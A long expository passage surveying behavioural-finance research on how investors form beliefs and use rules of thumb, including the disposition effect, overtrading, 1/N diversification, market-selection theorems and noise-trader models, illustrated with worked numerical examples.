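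People may also confuse a good economy with a good investment. In the pricing model, news that lifts the expected dividend from 3 to 3.15 raises the price from 60 to 63 at once, so anyone who buys afterwards can still expect 5%. Peter Andre, Philipp Schirmer and Johannes Wohlfart described companies that had received good news some weeks earlier and asked people to forecast the return on their shares. Academic experts mostly expected nothing unusual, because the price would already have adjusted. Households and financial professionals commonly expected higher returns. They ignored the price in their explanations, and further experiments suggested that they were unfamiliar with the idea that it adjusts, rather than just inattentive to it. "Buy companies with good prospects" is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it leaves out the price. It would also help explain why so many people expect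 high returns when prices are already high.

### From stated beliefs to trades and prices

Even sincere forecasts matter little to markets if people do not act on them. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, surveyed American clients of the fund company Vanguard every two months and matched their answers to their accounts. The 2020 revision covers 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

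Giglio and colleagues confirmed that optimists hold more shares, but the link was weak. An investor who expected one percentage point more from shares over the next year had 0.7 points more of their portfolio in them. The standard formula for this holding divides the expected gain by risk aversion times variance. With a standard deviation of 20% and a risk aversion of 4, one extra point of expected return should add 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 points. Giglio and colleagues estimate that the gap is roughly a factor of ten at the usual parameter values, and errors in measuring beliefs explain little of it.

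Combining this figure with Greenwood and Shleifer's gives a rough estimate of how much extrapolation affects portfolios. After an extra 20% rise in the market, investors expect returns to be 1.8 points higher, so they would want about 1.3 points more of their portfolio in shares. An investor who had 60% in shares and did nothing during such a rise would end up with 64%, so extrapolation moves the typical portfolio less than failing to rebalance.

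Investors differed widely in how strongly they responded to their own beliefs. The response was stronger among those who were wealthier, were more confident, traded more often or checked their accounts more. For someone with all these traits and a tax-advantaged account, it was about three times the average. Rational inattention predicts that people with more at stake will respond more. It less easily explains why a change in beliefs did not predict when an investor would trade, only how much they bought or sold once they did. Someone who rationed attention sensibly would be more likely to trade after a large change of mind.

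People also disagreed persistently. Between 40% and 60% of the variation in beliefs came from lasting differences between individuals, and only about 5% from changes in the average over time. Age, wealth, past returns and other characteristics did little to explain who was optimistic. Most work on extrapolation, including Greenwood and Shleifer's, studies how the average moves. It may describe that well but explain little about how any one investor arrives at a forecast.

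Surveys cannot show how far these beliefs move prices. *X-CAPM* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) models a market in which some investors extrapolate past price changes and the others are fully rational. The model reproduces many features of actual share prices and, unlike Campbell and Cochrane's, also agrees with the surveys. So extrapolation could be moving prices, but the size of its effect depends on the investors who trade with the extrapolators.

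Moll recommends calculating the prices that would follow from the beliefs people report, which the pricing model can do crudely. Suppose half the traders extrapolate and forecast 70, while the other half forecast 60. If both halves respond equally strongly to their beliefs, the price is 64.8, as before, even if everyone responds weakly, because the two sides' orders shrink in proportion. If the extrapolators respond only a tenth as strongly as the others, their forecast gets one eleventh of the weight and the price is 60.9. Vanguard's records show how strongly its clients respond, but the price also depends on how strongly companies, hedge funds and other professionals trade against them.

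## Do traders act on rules of thumb, and do they learn from losses?

Records of real trades do not show why people traded, so researchers test one motive after another to see which fits. The pattern they have studied most is the one Carla showed when she refused to sell her share at 82, though she knew it was worth 80, because she had paid 88.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

In 1985 Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman gave the name "disposition effect" to the habit of selling winning investments too early and holding losing ones too long. Terrance Odean measured it in 1998, using trades from 1987 to 1993 in 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. Each time a customer sold something, he compared every stock in the account with its average purchase price, then worked out what fractions of the available gains and losses the customer had taken. He used fractions because someone who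 owns eight stocks that have risen and two that have fallen will usually sell a winner even when choosing at random. Overall, customers took 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses.

Tax should encourage investors to do the opposite. Suppose Carla has a second share that also trades at 82 but cost her 74, and that she pays 25% tax on gains and can deduct losses. Selling the first share leaves her with 83.50, and selling the second leaves her with 80. If she has no view on which will do better, she should sell the loser. Odean's customers favoured selling losers only in December, just before the tax year ended, when they took 12.8% of their losses and 10.8% of their gains. They evidently knew about the tax advantage but ignored it until the deadline.

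Odean tested several other explanations. Investors may sell part of a winning holding because it has come to dominate the portfolio, but the gap remained when he looked only at sales of entire holdings. It also remained when he allowed for the higher cost of trading low-priced shares, which losers often are. Investors may also keep losers because they expect them to recover, or because they have information that prices don't yet reflect. If they were right, the losers they kept should have done better than the winners they sold, but the winners did 3.4 percentage points better over the following year. Ignatius (1999), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses? (Digest Summary)*, notes that the habit lowers returns most in taxable accounts.

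That result shows that a belief in recovery was wrong in those years, but investors may still have held it. Someone who wrongly expects a recovery makes a bad forecast, whereas Carla makes a bad choice. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, looked for signs of Carla's motive. If people simply disliked taking a loss, they should become much more willing to sell as soon as the price passes what they paid. The study found little evidence of such a jump. Instead, the chance of a sale rose with the size of the gain or loss, so that investors who had bought recently were much more likely to sell a big loser than a small one. A large price move in either direction may simply make people reconsider.

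A change to the trading screens at a Chinese broker provided a cleaner test. The new screen made each share's purchase price more prominent but gave customers no new information. Cary Frydman and Baolian Wang reported in 2020 that the disposition effect grew by 17% after the change. The new screen had no bearing on any company's prospects, so a belief that losing shares will recover cannot easily explain the increase. Customers seem to have given the purchase price more weight because it was easier to see.

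### The price of trading often

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household replaced 75% of its shares each year and earned 16.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Households that traded most, replacing more than 8.8% of their shares each month, earned 11.4% a year, and those that traded least earned 18.5%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $19,100 for the households that traded most and $27,700 for those that traded least.

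Before costs, the two groups earned almost the same, so the frequent traders lost because of trading costs, not because they held worse shares. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, put the fixed part of the commission at about $56 per purchase and $61 per sale. Including the smaller variable part and the gap between buying and selling prices, the total cost of buying and later selling shares was about 2.2% of their value for a $12,500 holding and about 5.2% for a $3,000 holding.

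Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, since people who overrate their own information will trade on it even when it is worth less than the commission. They tested this in 2001 by comparing men with women, because psychologists had found men more overconfident about tasks such as managing money. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading cut their returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 points for women.

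Odean found in 1999 that the stocks brokerage customers bought returned about 3.3 percentage points less over the following year than the stocks they sold, even before trading costs. The shortfall remained when he left out trades that customers might have made to raise cash, cut tax, rebalance or reduce risk. Overconfidence in worthless information would have cost them no more than commissions and the bid-ask spread, so these customers seem to have had some information and misread it.

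Bonaparte and colleagues argue that frequent trading can be rational. In their model, a household holds bonds, which it can sell for free, and shares, which are costly to trade. When its income falls, it sells bonds first and sells shares only when the bonds run low. Some households therefore have to trade a lot and pay the costs, even though every decision is the best available. The model reproduced the link between heavy trading and low returns after costs. Adding false beliefs, such as trust in a worthless tip from an adviser, did not improve the fit.

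However, the model has only one kind of share, so it covers moves between shares and bonds but not swaps of one share for another. The customers Odean studied did worst on those swaps, and a need for cash cannot explain them, since a swap raises none. The results also depend on the model's design. Bonaparte and Cooper had concluded from a 2010 version with a single asset that neither rational nor overconfident households fitted the facts.

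In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023) also object that Barber and Odean's data are old and come from a single broker, with 42% of the accounts in the western states. That is a good reason not to apply the 7-point penalty to today's investors, many of whom pay no commission, but it does not explain why customers in the 1990s paid so much for trades that earned them nothing.

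### What professionals do when they sell

Amateurs may trade badly because they lack training and time. Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2023), in *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, studied professionals who managed portfolios averaging $573 million. They compared each purchase with putting the same money into a randomly chosen share the fund already owned, and each sale with selling a different holding at random. This method does not require a theory of risk, and it allows for funds often having to buy or sell something on a given day.

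Fund managers' purchases beat the random alternative by more than one percentage point over the following year. Their sales did worse than selling randomly chosen holdings would have, by between half a point and one point.

The managers were also much more likely to sell the holdings that had risen or fallen most than those in the middle, but they showed no such tendency when buying. This differs from the disposition effect because it applies to extreme losers as well as extreme winners. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute it to attention, because managers research purchases carefully but often sell to fund the next purchase, and choose from the holdings that catch their eye. The managers made much better sales on days when a company reported its profits, and they had reason to look at it closely, than on other days.

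Careless selling is consistent with rational inattention only if little money is at stake. If a $573 million fund sold half its shares in a year and lost 0.7% on them by choosing carelessly, its clients would lose about $2 million, enough to pay for several analysts. Managers could hardly justify giving so little thought to sales unless they didn't know the size of the loss. They may not know, since funds rarely track shares after selling them.

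### Do fund investors adjust for risk?

The money moving in and out of funds shows how investors judge fund managers. The simplest standard for judging a manager is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), in which a fund's expected return above the interest rate is proportional to its beta, the percentage by which the fund tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Suppose the market earns 10 points more than the interest rate. Fund A has a beta of 1.5 and earns 13 points more than the interest rate, 2 less than the 15 the CAPM predicts. Fund B has a beta of 0.5 and earns 7 points more, 2 above the CAPM's prediction of 5. An investor who uses the CAPM moves money to B, and one who looks only at returns moves it to A.

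Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Assessing Asset Pricing Models Using Revealed Preference*, compared the direction of these mutual fund flows with the direction several models implied. Of the models in common use, the CAPM came closest to what investors did. Berk and van Binsbergen drew the bold conclusion that the CAPM is the best available account of how investors think about risk. But money moved in the direction the CAPM implied only a little more than 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and they acknowledge that a large fraction of the flows remains unexplained.

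Barber, Huang and Odean (2016), in *Which Factors Matter to Investors?*, found much the same pattern but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They split each fund's return into the part due to the market, the parts due to holding small companies, cheap shares, recent winners or particular industries, and a remainder that might reflect skill. Investors largely discounted the market part but rewarded managers for the other parts as if they all reflected skill. A fund that always buys small companies would therefore attract money after a good year for small companies, although a sophisticated investor would recognise that a cheap index fund could have delivered the same return. Wealthier investors used better benchmarks than others.

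Both readings assume that investors at least adjust for the market. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, argue that they probably adjust for nothing, and trace the apparent adjustment to a statistical problem. As a made-up example, suppose that in quiet months, when the market moves by 1%, each extra point of return brings a fund 0.20% more money, whatever the source of the return. In wild months, when the market moves by 10%, investors are distracted and each extra point brings only 0.05%. Differences in beta hardly affect returns in quiet months, so a regression on all the months together estimates the response to market-related returns almost entirely from the wild ones, at about 0.05. Skill differs between funds by the same amount in every month, so the estimated response to skill is about 0.125, midway between the two. Investors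 then appear to discount returns that come from the market, although they treated both kinds of return alike in every month.

Investors do seem to follow the star rating, from one to five, that the research company Morningstar gives each fund. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (2019), a summary of an early draft, Ben-David and colleagues report that ratings explained fund flows decisively better than any of the asset pricing models. In 2002 Morningstar began to rank funds against others of the same type instead of against all share funds. Investors kept following the stars even though their meaning had changed. Investors also chased past returns when they bought index funds, although those returns don't reflect stock-picking skill.

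This evidence is a problem for the theory that investors learn about managers by Bayes' rule, because many of the same patterns appear where there is nothing to learn. Following star ratings may still be reasonable, since they are free and quick to read, and an investor who tried to separate five kinds of risk using a few years of returns might well do no better.

### A one-line formula for price targets

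Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of share prices and have training that most fund investors lack. Ben-David and Chinco (2024), in *Expected EPS × Trailing P/E*, read 513 of their reports to see how the analysts set price targets for the coming year. The textbook method is to forecast a company's future payments and discount them to today. Most analysts instead multiplied the profit per share they expected by the share's recent ratio of price to profit.

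Suppose a company pays out all its profit of 3 a share, and the share trades at its fundamental value of 60, or 20 times profit. If an analyst now expects a profit of 3.15, the formula gives 63, and so does discounting at 5%. But if everyone last year had forecast a price of 70, the share would have traded at 69.5, or about 23 times profit. The formula would then give a target of 69.5 even if nothing about the company had changed. So the formula adjusts correctly for news about profits but carries over any error already in the price.

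Trailing price ratios account for 91% of the variation in analysts' price targets. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because multiplying last year's ratio by expected profit usually gives a figure near today's price, as would most other methods. The analysts' written explanations are better evidence, though they may describe how analysts justify a target to clients rather than how they arrived at it.

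In an earlier draft, Ben-David and Chinco use a model to show that the formula can be right on average, because prices are mostly backward-looking. If enough investors value shares with the formula, an analyst forecasting next year's price should use it too. The laboratory participant who gave up forecasting 60 was in the same position.

### Improving or giving up

A bad rule does less harm if the people who use it learn from their losses. In many records, fewer investors lose money as they gain experience, but this can happen either because investors learn or because the losers quit. Suppose 50 novices lose 6% a year and 50 gain 2%, an average loss of 2%. If 40 of the losers quit, the remaining 60 gain 0.7% on average. The group's average return has risen by 2.7 points, although nobody has become a better trader.

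In *Learning by Trading*, Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2010) followed individual Finnish investors over nine years to distinguish those who improved from those who quit. Some improved with experience, but a substantial part of the learning consisted of people discovering that they were bad at trading and stopping. Earlier researchers who compared experienced investors with novices, without accounting for those who quit, had greatly overestimated how fast people improve.

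Some trading habits can fade more than others. Feng and Seasholes (2005) tracked Chinese investors from their first trades and found that sophistication and experience together eliminated the reluctance to sell losers but reduced the eagerness to sell winners by only 37%.

The disposition effect can also slow learning. Suppose an investor has five shares that have risen and five that have fallen by the same amount, and sells four of the winners and one loser. Four of the five sales made a profit, although the portfolio as a whole made nothing. An investor who looks only at completed trades would conclude that the method works.

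Day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day, get feedback much faster than people who hold shares for years, so if any traders learn quickly, they should. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used Taiwan stock exchange data covering every trade to rank day traders by their results in each year from 1992 to 2006. The 500 best earned 0.38% a day after fees in the following year, so some day traders have skill that lasts, but fewer than 1% could reliably make money after fees.

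The low odds of being skilled make it hard to argue that most of the others were trading to find out whether they belonged to that 1%, even if trading is the only way to discover one's talent. Suppose one trader in a hundred is skilled and makes money on 60% of days, while the rest do so on 45%. A beginner who makes money on 12 of the first 20 days should raise their estimated chance of being skilled from 1% to only 2.4%. A beginner who started out thinking the chance was 50% would now put it at 71%. If only 8 of the 20 days were good, this overconfident beginner would instead put it at 18% and might well quit.

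Beginners who optimise and beginners who use rules of thumb both learn from losses, so the well-established fact that losing traders quit more often doesn't show which kind they are. In a 2018 draft, Barber, Lee and colleagues report that more than three quarters of Taiwanese day traders stopped within two years. The amounts people trade are better evidence. Someone who trades to test their ability should start small and trade heavily only after a run of good results, so proven winners should account for most of the trading. In *Learning, Fast or Slow*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that traders with a history of losses accounted for 74% of the volume, and that day traders as a whole lost money. They concluded that people learn, but start with far too high an opinion of their own ability.

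Trading records cannot rule out that some of these people knowingly paid for the excitement of trading, as others do when they buy lottery tickets. But this would be an odd defence of the view that traders optimise, since prices would then depend partly on how much people enjoy trading.

### When dividing equally is the sensible rule

Some rules of thumb survive because they are hard to beat. An investor can divide money equally among the available assets, which takes no data and no calculation. The American economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide it optimally, and later admitted that he had split his own retirement savings equally between shares and bonds.

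Markowitz's method chooses the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk. For a single asset it gives the same kind of answer as the demand formula in the pricing model. For two assets with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the optimal difference between the two holdings is

w₁ − w₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (aσ²(1 − ρ))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected returns and a is the investor's risk aversion. Suppose two shares have exactly the same prospects, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.8, and that a is 4. The right answer is to hold equal amounts. An investor who estimates the expected returns from ten years of data will find a difference between them, purely by chance, of typically about 4 percentage points. The formula turns this into a difference of 125% of the investor's wealth, so the investor might borrow and sell one share in order to buy more of the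 other. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, so cutting it to a tenth would take a thousand years of data.

In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 versions of the optimal method, many of them designed to reduce estimation error. They used seven sets of market data and judged each method on later returns that it had not used. No version consistently beat equal division on measures including the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation. They also calculated how much data the basic version would need to beat equal division, given the typical behaviour of American shares. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50, whereas investors typically use 120 months.

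Gigerenzer turned the second figure into a well-known story about the power of simple rules, in which investors should wait five hundred years before trusting the mathematics. Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind the story is messier. The figure applies to the basic method, which takes every average return at face value, not to every attempt to optimise.

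Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the poor results of optimised portfolios on short samples, which often imply absurd expected returns, rather than on optimising itself. When they used much longer records, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. One such assumption is that all assets have the same expected return, so the investor needs to estimate only the risks, which a few years of data measure far better than average returns. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025), in a paper of the same title, repeat the case and object that equal division ignores everything an investor knows about returns, risks and correlations. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that even a modest ability to forecast makes optimising worthwhile.

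This dispute is narrower than it looks, because everyone in it agrees that an investor who puts ten years of average returns into Markowitz's formula will probably get poor results. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why dividing money equally among assets does so well. If one common risk affects all the assets and their other risks cancel out in a large portfolio, equal division gets closer to the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows.

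Dividing money equally among assets works only if the assets are broadly alike, and the rule does not specify what counts as an asset. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that some American employees spread their pension contributions evenly over whatever funds their plan offered. An employee who does this puts 80% into shares if the plan has four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20% if it has one share fund and four bond funds, even though their tolerance for risk is the same. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang later found, in the records of half a million employees, that most chose three or four funds however many the plan offered, and divided their money roughly equally among those. The plan's list of funds therefore matters less, but the allocation then depends on which three or four funds they choose.

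### An error or an economy?

A rule of thumb is a sensible shortcut if a better choice would have taken more effort or money than it was worth, but trading records do not show how much it would have taken. A broker could test this by picking half its customers at random and showing them, whenever they were about to sell, what each of their holdings would bring in after tax. Customers who had been selling winners only to save effort would then sell the loser, which in Carla's case is worth 3.50 more. Carla would still sell the winner.

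A customer who expects losers to recover would do the same, so the broker would also need to ask for a forecast of each holding at the time of the sale. Giglio and colleagues matched forecasts to accounts, but they asked about the market as a whole, not the shares people were choosing between. The broker could then tell a third group how earlier customers' winners and losers had done after the sale. This should change the forecasts and sales of people with a mistaken belief, but not those of people who dislike admitting a loss.

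Fund companies could run a similar test on professionals by paying analysts, for half of their portfolios, to research what to sell as thoroughly as what to buy. If the extra return exceeded the analysts' salaries, the managers were wrong to neglect selling.

Equal division would be the hardest rule to judge in this way. Suppose an optimised portfolio has a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, equal division has 0.4, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. Establishing the difference at the usual two standard errors would take nearly a hundred years of returns. Researchers can use fewer years if they pool data from many countries and asset classes, provided they fix the method before they look at the results. An individual investor, with perhaps forty years of saving, could not learn from experience which was better.

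## Do heuristic traders lose their money and disappear?

Even investors who never discover that their rules are bad could stop affecting prices if they kept losing money to better forecasters. Friedman relied on this argument. Economists test it with models in which richer traders place larger bets, which they don't do in the pricing model.

### Betting against a better forecaster

Suppose a fair coin decides each period which of two securities pays off. Fay believes that heads has a probability of 0.5, and Gus believes it is 0.6. Each starts with $100 and has logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% gain brings the same satisfaction at any level of wealth. To maximise expected utility, each divides their money in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Fay puts $50 on each side, while Gus puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails.

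The $200 goes to those who backed the winning side. After heads, Gus has 60/110 of it, or $109.09, and Fay has $90.91. After tails, Gus has $88.89 and Fay has $111.11. Each toss therefore multiplies Gus's wealth, relative to Fay's, by

probability Gus gave to the result / probability Fay gave to the result

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. It is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so one of each leaves Gus with 96% of his former relative wealth, and seventeen of each leave him with half. His relative wealth typically halves every 34 tosses, or 34 years if there is one toss a year. But he still has a 30% chance of being richer than Fay after 34 tosses and a 14% chance after 100.

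A claim that pays $1 if the coin lands heads costs 55 cents at first, the average of the two traders' beliefs weighted by wealth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that the price then moves exactly like the forecast of a Bayesian who initially thought Fay and Gus equally likely to be right. Neither trader learns anything, but the price approaches 50 cents as money moves to Fay.

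The price can end up no more accurate than the best trader's belief. If Hal, who believes the probability is 0.35, takes Fay's place, the price starts at 47.5 cents, closer to the truth than either trader. But Hal's error is larger than Gus's, so Gus ends up with nearly all the money and the price goes to 60 cents. Selection has undone the cancelling of errors that Muth relied on. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same criticism of earlier selection models and gives conditions under which a crowd can stay accurate if some traders lean partly on the market consensus.

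### What the theorems require

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save, accurate forecasters drive out inaccurate ones and prices converge to their rational-expectations values. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that when the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits and markets are complete (traders can bet on every possible event), only patience and beliefs determine who survives, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk.

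When the odds never change, as with the coin, each trader has a survival index:

index = log(discount factor) − average of log(true probability / believed probability)

The discount factor measures patience, and with logarithmic utility it is also the fraction of wealth that a trader saves each period. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. Gus's wrong belief lowers his index by 0.0204, so a little extra patience can make up for it. If Fay saves 95% of her wealth and Gus saves 97% of his, Gus slowly takes over the market and the price converges to his wrong forecast.

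According to the theorems, accurate traders have the advantage whether or not they optimise, so a heuristic that happens to suit the market can beat careful learning. Suppose Fay has never studied the coin and simply treats any two outcomes as equally likely. Ivy is a Bayesian learner who starts out treating every probability as equally plausible and updates after each toss. If 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, Ivy has 12% of Fay's wealth despite reasoning perfectly, and Gus, who never changes his mind, has 13%. After 400 tosses, half of them heads, Ivy still has 6% of Fay's wealth, while Gus has almost nothing. Blume and Easley proved more generally that Bayesian learners with more quantities to estimate learn more slowly and fall behind those with fewer.

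### A slow process

Real traders bet on average returns, which are much harder to judge than a coin. Suppose a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%, and a trader with logarithmic utility overestimates its average by 2 percentage points. Gallup's respondents raised their forecasts by about that much after a very good year for shares. The trader's relative wealth then typically falls by ½ × (2/20)², or 0.5%, a year and takes 139 years to halve. An error of 5 points would halve it in 22 years. Trading daily instead of yearly does not speed this up, because a year of daily returns contains no more information about the average than one yearly return.

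Hongjun Yan reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008). In Yan's model, investors with wrong beliefs about economic growth cannot survive if everyone has the same preferences, but with realistic numbers their elimination is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market.

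Trading costs reduce traders' wealth faster than bad forecasts do. At the returns Barber and Odean reported, the wealth of the most active households would halve relative to that of the least active in about 11 years. But most of the lost money goes to brokers and dealers, not to better forecasters.

The theorems also assume that the same traders stay in the market forever. Suppose instead that Fay and Gus represent two large groups, that there is one toss a year, and that 3% of all wealth passes each year to new investors, half of whom share Gus's belief. Gus's group would then hold nearly 40% of the wealth on average, however long the market ran. Taiwan's day traders are an extreme case of such replacement. As a group they lost money in each of the 15 years that Barber and colleagues studied. Most individuals soon quit, but new traders took their place.

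Traders who enter the market are not necessarily better than those they replace. *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?* (2021) reports that successive generations of traders became less disciplined. It also reports that the proportion of noise traders, who trade on worthless signals as if they were information, rose during the 2008–09 financial crisis.

### Higher returns without survival

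Friedman assumed that traders who push prices away from fundamental value lose money by doing so. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) built a model in which such traders can earn more than rational traders. Informed traders in the model cannot always wait for prices to recover, because everyone buys assets when young and must sell them when old.

Suppose a share is certain to pay a dividend of 5 every period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 100. Half the traders are noise traders, who overestimate the next price by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The price is still risky, because nobody knows how optimistic the next generation of noise traders will be. A rational trader who sells the share short may have to buy it back from people who are even more optimistic.

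If traders dislike risk enough for the share to have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, its average price is 96.2. The noise traders' optimism raises the price, but the risk they create lowers it by more. Noise traders hold 1.91 shares each on average, and rational traders hold 0.09. Noise traders earn 25 cents per period more than they would from the safe asset, compared with 13 cents for rational traders.

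Noise traders also lose something by buying most when other noise traders are buying and the price is high, as Friedman expected. They come out ahead only if their optimism is steady enough. The model's equations imply that

Sharpe ratio of the share > (1 + r) × standard deviation of their errors / average error

With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the average error has to be more than 2.6 times the standard deviation. Noise traders who are as often pessimistic as optimistic always earn less than rational traders.

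De Long and colleagues warned that higher average returns do not guarantee survival, because noise traders also take more risk. Suppose two people start with $100 each and bet all their money, at even odds, on every toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows the probability and puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails. The other thinks the probability is 90% and splits his money 90% to 10%. If ten tosses produce six heads, she ends up with $122 and he ends up with $5. But his average over all possible results is $441 and hers is $148, because a few extremely lucky runs raise his average.

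In a second paper, from 1991, De Long and colleagues argued that a lucky minority could keep noise traders rich as a group even if most of them fell behind. Blume and Easley object that this requires an infinite number of traders. In any real population, the lucky minority eventually disappears too. About one in 400 bettors like the second one would still be ahead after 100 tosses, but fewer than one in a trillion would be after 1,000.

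Bad rules can also spread because people copy them. Wang (2014), in *Behavioural Biases and Evolutionary Dynamics in an Agent-Based Financial Market*, calls the movement of wealth towards successful strategies passive learning, and the movement of investors towards them active learning. De Long and colleagues studied a version of active learning in which a few newcomers in each generation copy whichever type has earned more. In the example, noise traders multiply if they make up more than about 48.5% of the market and dwindle otherwise. If newcomers consider risk as well as returns, noise traders always dwindle, so they can last in this model only if newcomers chase returns, as many mutual fund investors do.

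### Clients who leave at the worst moment

Even patient traders may not control the money they invest. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing, as managing money for clients who do not understand the strategy and judge it by its past returns. This replaces the assumption that arbitrageurs use their own capital or can always raise more.

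In their numerical example, scaled up here, a company has a million shares worth $100 each. Pessimistic noise traders are willing to spend $70 million on them and a fund spends $20 million, so the price is $90. The noise traders then become more pessimistic and will spend only $60 million. The price falls, the fund's clients withdraw 20 cents for every dollar it has lost, and the withdrawals push the price down further. The price settles at $76.36, and the fund has $16.36 million left. The fund has cut its holding from 222,000 shares to 214,000, even though each share is now certain to return 31%. If the clients had restored the fund to $20 million, the price would have been $80.

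The clients' behaviour can be rational, since they cannot tell whether the fund lost money because noise traders became more confused or because its manager is incompetent. In the example, a cautious manager protects against withdrawals by investing less at the start if the chance of a further fall is above 35%, but this leaves the first mispricing larger.

Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that clients may be slow to withdraw their money, that managers can spread their bets, and that some funds restrict when clients can leave. But they reply that lenders usually demand their money back quickly after losses, and that outsiders with spare cash rarely know the market well enough to step in. On average, the arbitrageurs in their model make money and push prices towards fundamental value, as Friedman claimed, but they are least able to correct prices when those prices are furthest from fundamental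 value.

### Wrong beliefs that encourage saving

The selection theorems fail if traders cannot bet on every event. In Blume and Easley's example, two traders can save only by buying the same asset. One knows that it will double their money each period, and the other believes that it will triple it. No security lets the first trader bet against the optimist's forecast, so the optimist's only mistake is to save too much. By the tenth period, the trader with the correct belief has 2.5% of their combined wealth. Real investors also face missing markets and borrowing limits. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulated a market in which households could borrow only against collateral, and traders without rational expectations survived.

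In a 2020 paper, Jaroslav Borovička showed that traders with wrong beliefs can survive even when traders can bet on everything. He dropped the assumption that people's satisfaction is a simple sum over periods. Under that assumption, one number describes both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. Recursive preferences allow the two to differ, as QuantEcon's lecture on his work, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, explains.

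A trader with wrong beliefs may lose so much that others come to set the prices. The trader then thinks those prices are badly wrong and expects a high return from betting against them. If the trader is very willing to postpone spending for a high return, they will save more, and the extra saving can offset the losses from bad bets. In an earlier draft, *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2013) found cases in which both types survive and cases in which the type with less accurate beliefs dominates.

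Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on traders who distrust unknown odds and prepare for the worst case. These traders either disappear from the market or survive without influencing prices in the long run.

### Influence without wealth

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that irrational traders can have a significant effect on prices even when their wealth has become negligible.

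Traders with little wealth can still move prices, as a variation on the coin market shows. The true chance of a crash is 0.1% per period, but a group with 1% of all wealth thinks it is 10%. Everyone else has the right probability. Insurance that pays $1 in a crash then costs 0.199 cents instead of 0.1 cents, so the group nearly doubles the price. If the crash happens, the group will own about half of all wealth. In this simple market the effect fades as the group loses money, but under other preferences it may not. Kogan and colleagues later found that the effect on prices depends on how much traders' shares of consumption vary, not on how large those shares are.

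Prices can therefore be wrong even if accurate forecasters hold nearly all the money in a market, particularly the prices of assets that pay off only in rare events. Surveys that average investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, could miss this mispricing entirely.

### Markets as ecologies

Selection among fixed beliefs leaves out the possibility that a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. In 2004 the financial economist Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, in which investors follow rules of thumb, adjust them by trial and error, and compete for limited profits. A market's efficiency then depends on how many competitors it has and how much profit is available. For example, Lo expected the market for US Treasury bonds to be much more efficient than the market for Renaissance paintings, because far more traders compete in it for smaller gains.

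In a mathematical model from 2002, J. Doyne Farmer treated the money invested in a strategy like the population of a species. The money grows when the strategy is profitable, but it also moves prices, so each strategy changes the profits of the others. Farmer estimated that a market would take years or decades to eliminate a profitable pattern, and that patterns created by trend followers would last longer than those created by value investors, who buy when a share seems cheap.

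Maarten Scholl, Anisoara Calinescu and Farmer simulated such a market in 2021, with value investors, trend followers and noise traders. The return on each strategy depended strongly on how much money followed it. Near the efficient point, more money in any one strategy raised the returns of the other two. The market would have moved slowly to the efficient point without random shocks, but with shocks of a realistic size, traders could not easily tell which strategy was better, and the market spent long periods away from that point.

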